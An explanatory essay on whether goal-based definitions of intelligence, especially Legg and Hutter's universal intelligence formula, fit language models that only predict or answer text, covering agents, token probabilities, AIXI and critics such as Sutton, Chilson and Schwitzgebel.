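# Defining Intelligence by Goal Achievement, and Why Language Models Fit the Definition Badly

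## Agents, goals and what a language model computes

Researchers in artificial intelligence have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. One influential definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put in its best-known mathematical form in 2007. This definition suits a robot, an animal or a game-playing program better than it suits a large language model, which is a program that predicts text. In its simplest use, a language model takes a question, returns an answer and does nothing more until another question arrives. It may answer hard questions in law or mathematics better than most people can, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It is therefore unclear how to score a language model under this definition, and on some readings it scores low.

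On some accounts, a system can be capable without being an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists five elements that an agent needs, and holds that a system missing any of them may "react, execute, optimize, or respond" but is not an agent, however capable it is. On this view, anyone who defines intelligence through agency must either deny intelligence to a system that answers questions well or find an agent somewhere inside it. The choice depends largely on what "agent" and "goal" mean, and the usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error.

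### The parts of an agent

An agent is a system that uses what it observes to choose actions aimed at some outcome. For a chess player, the observations are the positions after each of her opponent's replies, and the actions are her moves. The environment is whatever exchanges signals with her, and it consists of the board, the opponent and the scoring rule that turns a finished game into a result. The reward is the number she receives, such as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

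Her policy is the rule that determines her next move from everything she has seen so far. If she varies her play, the rule gives a probability for each possible move. For a game history h, a policy π gives a probability π(a | h) for every available action a, and these probabilities add up to 1. A beginner's policy might be as simple as "take any piece that is free" and a grandmaster's would be too long to fit in a book, but both are policies in the same sense.

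This doesn't settle whose goal counts. Suppose the woman is playing her eight-year-old nephew and loses narrowly on purpose. She does badly by the scoring rule but very well by her own standard. Winning is an assigned goal here, meaning a standard of success that a tester or user sets and that the player need not care about. Losing narrowly is her own goal, meaning an outcome she pursues regardless of who is keeping score.

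Definitions of "agent" differ in the kind of goal they require. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) requires perception, action and goal-directedness. It accepts any goal, but notes that stronger definitions require the goal to be somehow intrinsic to the agent. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) quotes two older, very different definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser require an autonomous agent to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", which few people would say a thermostat has.

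Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, takes a position between these. Bent allows an agent's goals to come from outside or within, but also requires the system to change its environment in a lasting way, plan over several steps, and keep track of state from one interaction to the next. Bent argues that basic chatbots fail to qualify because they only map an input to an output. The same chatbots could qualify under Russell and Norvig's definition, with incoming text as perception and outgoing text as action. So the choice of definition can determine whether a chatbot counts as an agent, even before anyone examines how it works.

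Tasks can also be passive or interactive. In a passive task, an agent's outputs do not affect what it sees next. For example, the chess player might go through the printed record of an old game, guessing each move before she uncovers it. Her guesses, good or bad, do not change the next move on the page. Playing a live opponent is an interactive task, because each of her moves affects what happens afterwards, and a careless one may lead to a loss twenty moves later. Much the same knowledge of chess helps with both tasks, but only the live game requires her to choose moves that bring about the result she wants.

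### From probabilities to sentences

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that the model outputs this probability distribution, rather than the single next word that popular accounts often describe, and that a separate step has to choose a token. The chatbot program then adds the chosen token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end.

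*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is". A good model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" (the old West German capital) a much smaller one, and "Paris" one smaller still. With invented numbers, the output might look like this:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.900 |
| a | 0.030 |
| Bonn | 0.010 |
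| Paris | 0.001 |
| all other tokens together | 0.059 |

The program now draws a token at random in proportion to these numbers. Nine times in ten it draws "Berlin"; about once in a thousand it draws "Paris". Say it draws "Berlin". The text has become "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, perhaps 0.6 for a full stop and 0.2 for a comma. The chance that the program continues the prompt with exactly "Berlin" and a full stop is the product, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The same multiplication gives the probability of a text of any length:

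P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) works through a version in which the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation every time. The model computes a fixed function from text to probabilities, and any randomness comes from how the program uses those probabilities to pick a token.

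In a model that has only learned to predict text, these probabilities estimate how similar text usually continues. A high probability "means typical, not correct" (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). If the training text often named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that accurately reflected that text would give "Sydney" a substantial probability. Such a model gets Berlin right because most people who write about the German capital get it right.

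The expression P(next token | text so far) has the same form as the chess player's π(a | h), so one can treat any language model as a policy whose actions are tokens. But a table of the odds of rain given the past week's weather also has this form, and nobody considers the table an agent. An agent chooses actions to bring about an outcome, and whether any language model does so is disputed.

Predicting existing text is a passive task, because the text is already written and no guess can change it. Generating text is less clearly passive. Each token that the program draws becomes part of the input and changes the probabilities of everything after it, though this feedback need not affect anything outside the model's own text. An ordinary written exam is passive from one question to the next, because the system's answer to question 11 doesn't change question 12.

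### Base models, chatbots, reasoning models and agents

People use the name "language model" for at least four kinds of system. Suppose someone types, "Find me the cheapest train from Leeds to Bristol on Friday."

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It might continue the traveller's request with a second request of the same kind, because such requests appear in lists, or with a reply like a stranger's on a travel forum. Either continuation is likely, so the traveller would get help only by luck. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025) explains that a base model cannot do a chatbot's job without further training on prompts paired with suitable responses. After that training, it produces an answer much as it would complete any other text. The resulting chatbot acts only when someone prompts it, so it would tell the traveller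 how to look for cheap fares and then do nothing more until prompted again.

A reasoning model has also gone through reinforcement learning. Developers give it problems with answers that a computer can check, let it write out long working, and adjust it so that working that leads to right answers becomes more probable. If the traveller pasted in a timetable with fares, such a model might compare routes over several hundred words before naming a train. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) shows that the choice of training and inference method affects how one can interpret a model's outputs. After training on rewards, a high probability reflects partly what people tend to write and partly what scored well. In use, though, the system may still only take a question and return an answer.

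A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps. The model writes a command, and the surrounding program executes it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. For the traveller, the system might search a booking site, meet an error, try another site and come back with a ticket. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, stress that the model itself is stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of earlier exchanges, so the surrounding program has to put their text back in. They add that the same prompt can produce different behaviour on different runs and that small changes of wording can alter a system's apparent goals and plans. They conclude that these systems are not agents in the normal sense, though they acknowledge that this is a minority view. Their objection bears most directly on how stable the goals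 are over time, and a system can work towards an assigned goal for an afternoon even if its goals are not stable over longer periods.

In practice, chatbots and agents overlap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) treats OpenAI's ChatGPT as a conversational tool and its Codex as an agentic one. But in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called an external tool, and only 60.3% of Codex turns did.

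The same model can also serve in either role. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, compared sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, with sessions in its chat and Cowork products. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. An automated classifier rated the system's autonomy from 1 to 5, and Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared only sessions running on its Sonnet models. The gap is modest, and people may use the products for different work, but it suggests that some of what looks like agency depends on the program around the model and on how people use it. If so, we can't properly say whether Claude is an agent without specifying how it is running.

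By late 2026, much of the use of language models had moved to agents. Agents produced more than half of the output tokens of OpenAI's business customers in the European Union by the end of September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026), although token counts give more weight to systems that write a lot per request. On consumer ChatGPT plans, practical guidance, writing and information-seeking still made up about 70% of messages that month, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). The puzzle about goals concerns systems that only predict or answer, and it applies much less to an agent that spends an hour booking trains.

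### What a definition of intelligence is for

A definition of a vague word cannot be correct in the way that a measurement can. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced this problem with "probability", proposed treating such definitions as replacements, which substitute a more exact concept for an inexact everyday one for some purpose. He called this explication. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, lists four qualities he wanted in the replacement, each a matter of degree.

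The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that it can be used in most of the same cases. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies Carnap's tests to six definitions of intelligence, and illustrates a failure of similarity by defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. That definition is exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what anyone meant by the word. Similarity need not be perfect. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists excluded them because a narrower concept served biology better. A definition of intelligence that gives a low score to something that answers questions superbly also departs from the way many people talk, which is acceptable if the new definition is more useful in some other way.

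Exactness requires clear rules for using the new concept, which tie it to other concepts that are already clear. Chen adds that any definition meant to cover both people and machines must use words that mean the same thing for both. "Memory" fails this condition because one can add more memory to a computer but not to a person. "Goal" may fail too, if a definition doesn't specify whether it means the system's own goal or one that a tester has assigned.

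Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helps state general laws and connects with established theories. Zoologists made the concept of fish more fruitful by excluding whales. Carnap ranked simplicity last, using it only to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other tests.

The tests can conflict. Scientific concepts have often moved from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature in degrees. Carnap thought this progression typical, but he allowed that some psychological concepts may have no adequate numerical version. Assigning a number to such a concept would make it more exact but less fruitful, and any formula that reduces intelligence to a single score may have this problem.

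Peter Strawson objected to this procedure, arguing that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once stated precisely. His work on probability partly supports him. He found that people who disputed the nature of probability were using one word for two concepts: the degree to which evidence confirms a statement and the long-run frequency of an event. In his view, no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also name two concepts, answering well and getting things done.

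## Intelligence defined as the ability to achieve goals

The best-known definitions of intelligence in AI are about achieving goals. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" matter because achieving a goal usually takes more than thinking. If two couriers have equally good plans, but one has a van and the other a bicycle, they will deliver different numbers of parcels. The van adds to the courier's ability to achieve goals, but not to the computational part of that ability.

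McCarthy did not think his definition settled the matter. When asked for a solid definition that does not refer to human intelligence, he answered "not yet", because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He thought of intelligence as a set of mechanisms, and a program might have only some of them, so he saw no yes-or-no answer to whether a machine is intelligent. The chess programs of his day played at grandmaster level with few of the mechanisms that a human player uses, and compensated with enormous amounts of calculation. He took this as a sign that their programmers did not yet understand how to play chess efficiently. His definition also leaves open what a goal is, and Richard Sutton (2016), in *The Definition of Intelligence*, asks whether a thermostat has one.

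In *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed measuring a system's success by the fraction of possible outcomes that it would rank at least as high as the one it got. The smaller the fraction, the more powerful the system. Suppose a delivery firm has 1,048,576 possible schedules for the day, and a planning program finds the 1,024th best. Only one schedule in 1,024 is at least that good. Halving the possibilities ten times gives the same fraction, so the program has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. Finding the best schedule would take 20 bits.

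A program could score all 20 bits by checking every schedule, while an experienced dispatcher might find the same schedule after considering fifty. Yudkowsky therefore divides optimization power by the resources used, and concludes that intelligence is "efficient optimization". By this standard, biological evolution is powerful but stupid, because it uses far more time and material than human engineers do. His follow-up, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), also allows dividing by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making the system. "Cross-domain" adds the requirement that a system can optimize in many domains, which he thought people met and the AI programs of 2008 did not.

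Yudkowsky's method requires some knowledge of what the system prefers, and an observer may have to infer this from its behaviour. Someone who plays Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, will find it much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. Attributing a goal to Deep Blue is useful because doing so improves the prediction. His 2026 wording, in GreaterWrong's *Optimization*, adds that an optimization process searches for plans it predicts will hit the target. That fits Deep Blue better than it fits evolution, because evolution doesn't make predictions.

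In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about GPT-3, an early large language model, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He insisted that any such definition must specify the goal. For example, a basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is foolish for one trying to lose, and a tactic that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the idea of "general intelligence" in a machine is meaningless.

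### What Legg and Hutter took from psychology

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to cover all goals and environments with a single definition. Legg catalogued 71 definitions of intelligence, according to Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008). Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) develops their own, starting from ten that psychologists had proposed for people. W. F. Dearborn's was "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". David Wechsler, who devised some of the most widely used IQ tests, included acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as a person's skill in achieving whatever they want from life, whether good grades or a career in basketball.

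Legg and Hutter read all ten definitions as describing an individual facing some environment, problem or situation. The definitions also refer to succeeding, adapting or profiting, and Legg and Hutter argue that success implies a goal, though different people may have different goals. The emphasis on learning suggests that the individual doesn't fully know the environment in advance. They combine these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

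Other definitions they quote name abilities without mentioning success. Lewis Terman, who brought Binet's intelligence test to America, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly. V. A. C. Henmon defined it as the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person already has, and H. Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity". A statement by Linda Gottfredson, which 52 experts signed, lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly.

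Legg and Hutter object that Terman's definition only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. They challenge Henmon's definition by asking whether a library is intelligent because it contains a lot of knowledge. They accept everything on Gottfredson's list but treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. They think reasoning and planning matter because a person without them would achieve fewer goals in fewer environments, and that another creature might get the same results from abilities humans lack.

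Legg and Hutter's reply to Gottfredson shows that reasoning helps people achieve goals, but it doesn't follow that intelligence consists in achieving them. Stamina helps people win marathons, and a physiologist can still measure it in someone who never races. Legg and Hutter also chose their ten definitions because they seemed to share an outlook, so the survey shows that the goal-based view has a respectable history in psychology, but not that psychologists agree on it. How they classify a definition is also partly a matter of judgement. A year earlier, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) had put Gottfredson's statement among the definitions that equate intelligence with operating successfully in uncertain environments.

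### Why reward stands in for the goal

Legg and Hutter wanted to measure people, dogs, flies and robots on one scale, along with "disembodied systems" such as chatbots, classification systems and prediction algorithms. To test them all, an examiner has to convey to each system what counts as success. A sentence is enough for a person but not for a dog or, in 2007, for most programs, so Legg and Hutter did not assume that an agent understands language. They could have built the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have had only one goal.

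They borrowed their solution from animal training. A trainer who wants a dog to roll over gives it a treat when it does something close. In the formal version, the environment sends the agent a reward. The agent's goal in a narrow sense is always to collect as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense it can be almost anything, because the environment may reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or predicting tomorrow's weather.

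With this solution, low reward can mean either that a system is unable to do a task or that it hasn't worked out what the task is. Animal researchers know this problem well. A rat that fails in a maze may be unable to solve it, or it may not have worked out what the experimenter wants. Legg and Hutter warn that such results need careful interpretation. A system that could solve a puzzle as soon as someone explained the rules might earn little reward while it was still discovering, from rewards alone, that there was a puzzle to solve.

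Reward is a goal assigned to the agent. Legg and Hutter write of an agent that "actively pursues" its objective, and add that intelligence without any objective could not be observed. But their calculation uses only the system's actions and the reward it receives, so a system that wants the reward gets the same score as one that takes the same actions for some other reason.

Legg and Hutter also admit that putting the reward in the environment is a simplification. The pain of touching a hot stove, for example, arises inside the person who touches it. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and issues rewards. They did not want to give the agent full control over its own reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs.

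### From a coin game to a formula

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with the Two Coins Game. In each round, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up. The player wins both coins, a reward of $1, for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The history is the record of guesses, tosses and rewards so far. "Always guess one head" is a simple policy, π, which gives that guess a probability of 1 whatever the history.

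The environment, μ, similarly gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history up to and including the player's latest action. With fair coins, the probabilities of zero, one and two heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A player who always guesses one head therefore wins half the rounds, while a player who guesses at random wins a third.

Now suppose the coins are biased and each lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads come up in 64% of rounds and exactly one head in 32%. The fixed policy, which was the best with fair coins, now wins half as often as "always guess two". A policy that counts heads for a while and then switches if necessary will do well with both pairs of coins. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reflect this flexibility, so they score an agent across many environments.

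Before they can do that, they need to turn a long series of rewards into one number. They imagine an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and stays with it. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but the second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get.

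The usual method in reinforcement learning is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this because every factor leaves some tasks too long to plan for, and because each choice of factor would produce a different definition of intelligence. Instead, they admit only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total. An agent's value in an environment is then simply the total reward that it can expect to earn there:

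V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

The Two Coins Game as described breaks this rule, since a player can keep winning dollars forever. Ending the game after 100 rounds and paying 1/100 for each win fixes this. With the biased coins, a player who guesses one head for the first ten rounds and two heads after that has a value of 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.61. Another fix is to let the game continue forever but halve the prize each round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on. The same player then has a value of only about 0.32, because the first ten rounds carry almost all the prize money. The payment schedule determines how much an environment favours quick learning. The two fixed versions are different environments, and the final sum includes both.

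That sum covers every environment that stays within the limit on reward and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so Legg and Hutter cannot give them all equal weight. They give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which the test counts as wrong.

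Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A long, irregular string usually has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. K(μ) is the complexity of an environment's description, and the environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. These lengths depend partly on the programming language used.

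Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An elaborate, unpredictable environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which makes it both complex and easy. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because they want agents that follow Occam's razor to do well on average.

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is its value in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, all added up:

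Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers all the permitted environments, so an intelligent agent can still fail in a particular one. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player receives a note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will say yes, but this time the man will shoot them. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because the evidence up to then supported it.

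### A random agent, Deep Blue, a simple learner and AIXI

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to several agents to see whether it gives sensible results. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even the simplest pattern. It still scores above zero, since some environments give rewards no matter what the agent does. Legg and Hutter expect that only an agent that tries to do badly would score lower.

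Deep Blue also scores very low. It earns nearly the maximum in the chess environment, but chess takes a long program to describe and so has a tiny weight. In other environments, Deep Blue earns little because it can only play chess.

Their simple learner keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action that has paid best after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess. But a great many environments contain some pattern that such a table can exploit, so Legg and Hutter rank it above both the random agent and Deep Blue. A calculation with three environments and invented numbers shows why:

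| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Value for a chess specialist | Value for a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple game | 5 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Slightly longer game | 8 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chess | 100 | less than 10⁻³⁰ | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The specialist's total is about 0.0035 and the learner's about 0.0207, nearly six times as much. Chess makes no visible difference to either total, and a realistic description of chess would need far more than 100 bits. Likewise, skill at another complicated pursuit, such as diagnosing illness or drafting a contract, adds almost nothing to the score unless the agent can also handle a wide range of simple environments.

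Legg and Hutter never compare Deep Blue with the random agent, and their description doesn't settle which would do better. That depends on what Deep Blue would output outside a chess game. In the Two Coins Game, if it kept sending a signal that counted as "one head", it would win half the rounds with fair coins and beat random guessing. If the signal counted as "zero heads", it would win a quarter of the rounds and lose to random guessing.

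They then improve the simple learner in two ways. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. The original learner cannot discover this because its table leaves out its previous action, but a version with a longer memory can. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two rounds, but a learner that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom. A version that looks two steps ahead will climb. Each improvement raises the score, as it should.

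AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described earlier, ranks highest. Before each action, AIXI considers every permitted environment that could have produced its history and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It works out every way the future could unfold and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

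Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so AIXI was bound to come first, and its position is not independent evidence for the formula. They also cite a theorem that provides stronger evidence. It shows that AIXI eventually reaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so, which includes many prediction and classification problems as well as games. A high score therefore corresponds to real and very broad competence, at least at the top of the scale.

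Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses. They suggest that a person might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs. That would be awkward for a definition that began with descriptions of human intelligence, and would count against it on Carnap's test of similarity to the ordinary concept.

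### Reasons to define intelligence this way

The definition is not tied to human beings. An IQ score compares a person with other people, but this kind of comparison makes little sense for machines, which may be thousands of times better than one another and change every year. Success on an IQ test task can also indicate different things in people and machines. McCarthy points out that a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates with other mental abilities, whereas even a very limited computer can do it perfectly. Legg and Hutter base their scale on computation, which they regard as more fundamental than the skills any one species or culture values.

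The definition is also exact enough for people to prove things about it and criticise it precisely. However, nobody can calculate an agent's score, because nobody can calculate K. Legg and Hutter compare this problem to the one mathematicians face with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, then use statistical tests that detect only some regularities. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could have constructed a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would likewise keep the ideal definition and estimate the score, for example by generating random programs that describe environments and running the agent in each one.

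Another attraction of the definition is that it requires no knowledge of a system's inner workings. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in an unimaginably large table, and argued that it would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, they do not care how. They likewise treat understanding and consciousness as relevant only if they affect performance. This position is reasonable for an engineer who wants machines that work, but it will not persuade anyone who shares Block's intuition. It also removes the distinction McCarthy drew between a chess program that uses efficient mechanisms and one that relies on brute calculation.

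They also exclude efficiency, which Yudkowsky includes. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The example works well for the everyday meaning of "intelligent", but Yudkowsky's version may be more useful for comparing two methods of solving the same problem.

The weights are harder to defend. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome tying intelligence to performance across many environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, and they observe that scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, from particles to galaxies and from molecules to mammals. Legg and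 Hutter are right that an infinite collection of environments requires unequal weights. But many other sets of weights would also give a finite total, so the mathematics alone does not justify theirs. This objection applies only to the formula, not to the one-sentence definition.

### Whether general intelligence is a single quantity

Some comparisons do not depend on the weights. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. Decision theorists use the same reasoning to discard an option that is never better than an alternative and sometimes worse. As Dominitz and Manski explain, researchers largely agree on that step but have no single best way to choose among the options that remain. The comparison between Deep Blue and the simple learner does depend on the weights, because Deep Blue is better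 at chess and the simple learner is better almost everywhere else.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) keep the goal-based definition but drop the single score. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general as the range of goals and environments grows. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow skills to human level and then beyond. Schneider describes "savant systems", which far exceed people at some tasks, fall far short at others, and have no obvious place on such a scale.

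Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody has a neutral way to sort goals and environments into types and decide how much each type should count. One method might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, and another, equally plausible, might give it a very different score. They also stress that the usual choice of environments is narrow. Humans fail at almost everything in the deep sea or interstellar space, and cannot sense electric fields in water as some fish can. They suggest that calling a language model unintelligent because its server has no power in the desert would be as unfair as a dolphin calling humans unintelligent because they swim badly.

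One could reply that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed to a general factor, g. When abilities vary together, a single number loses little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even human abilities are so unified, and their argument is stronger for machines. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't prove that they have the other abilities of a person with the same score. Whether machine abilities vary together is an empirical question that the pattern in humans cannot settle.

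Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single test result, whether a bizarre mistake or an excellent performance, does not show whether a system has general intelligence. They use the example of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changes too small for people to see may cause a classifier to give an absurd label, and some critics conclude that it has learned nothing about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that human eyes miss. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

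This approach is less exact than Legg and Hutter wanted, and many questions about which of two systems is smarter will have no answer, but it still permits clear judgements where the differences are large. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure, so they do not share Pinker's view that general intelligence is a meaningless idea. They consider chatbots more general than a chess program and arguably still much narrower than a person. This comparison doesn't require chatbots to have goals of their own, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that an AI system's goals come from its makers.

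## The argument that goal-based definitions misjudge chatbots

One response to a chatbot that answers well but seems to want nothing is to reject the goal-based definition of intelligence. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is success at achieving goals.
2. A chatbot pursues no goals.
3. So a chatbot has little or no intelligence (from 1 and 2).
4. But a chatbot plainly has some intelligence.
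5. So intelligence is not success at achieving goals (from 3 and 4).

Richard Sutton accepts the first three lines but rejects line 4, however good a chatbot's answers are. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, partly reproduced in the newsletter Moontower, he endorses McCarthy's definition and says that anything without goals is "just a behaving system". Patel suggests that language models do have a goal, predicting the next token, and Sutton answers that this is not a goal.

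People who accept line 4 usually point to performance. In the *Nature* comment article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that current language models have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the university, describes their three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation; gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They put the leading models of early 2026 at the middle level. Line 4 requires far less, only that a chatbot has more intelligence than a stone.

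The argument works only if "goal" means the same thing in lines 1 and 2. If it means a goal of the system's own, line 1 is Sutton's view and line 2 is plausible, though disputed. If it means an assigned goal, line 1 is close to what Legg and Hutter calculate, but line 2 is false, or at least beside the point, because a chatbot that passes an exam has met the examiner's standard whether or not it was pursuing anything. Combining line 1 from Legg and Hutter with line 2 from Sutton therefore refutes neither of them.

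"Success" is also a stronger word than McCarthy or Legg and Hutter used. They wrote of an ability, which a person can have without ever using it. A fit woman who has never entered a race may still be able to run a marathon. Similarly, a system with no goals might be able to achieve many if somebody supplied them.

Another problem with line 3 is that "little or no intelligence" combines different complaints. Suppose a music school admits students by a singing test, and a pianist applies. The examiners might decline to mark her because the test is for singers. They might mark her singing and give her 2 out of 10. Or they might give her a 6 that reflects both her musicianship and her willingness to sing. She could object to each result for a different reason.

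Declining to mark the pianist corresponds to applying an agents-only definition to a chatbot that isn't an agent. The chatbot then has no score, which is different from a score of zero. Line 3 doesn't follow in this case, and the fair complaint is that the definition is too narrow. A low enough score does contradict line 4. The mixed score of 6 is a subtler failure because, whether it is high or low, nobody can tell from it how good a musician the pianist is.

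### An oracle that only answers

Chen and his colleagues consider the objection that language models lack agency. They concede that these models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user sets them a task. But they reply that intelligence does not require autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as answering accurately when asked and otherwise doing nothing. Most people would call such an oracle intelligent, and if they are right, a system can be intelligent without initiating goals.

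Will Conner, who describes himself as a novice on these questions, quotes the passage in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and finds its argument far too quick. He considers a rival view plausible, on which a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. Anyone who holds this view will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent, so the example assumes what Chen and his colleagues need to show. Chen and his colleagues add that people should not confuse intelligence with autonomy merely because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner replies that neither remark addresses the concern.

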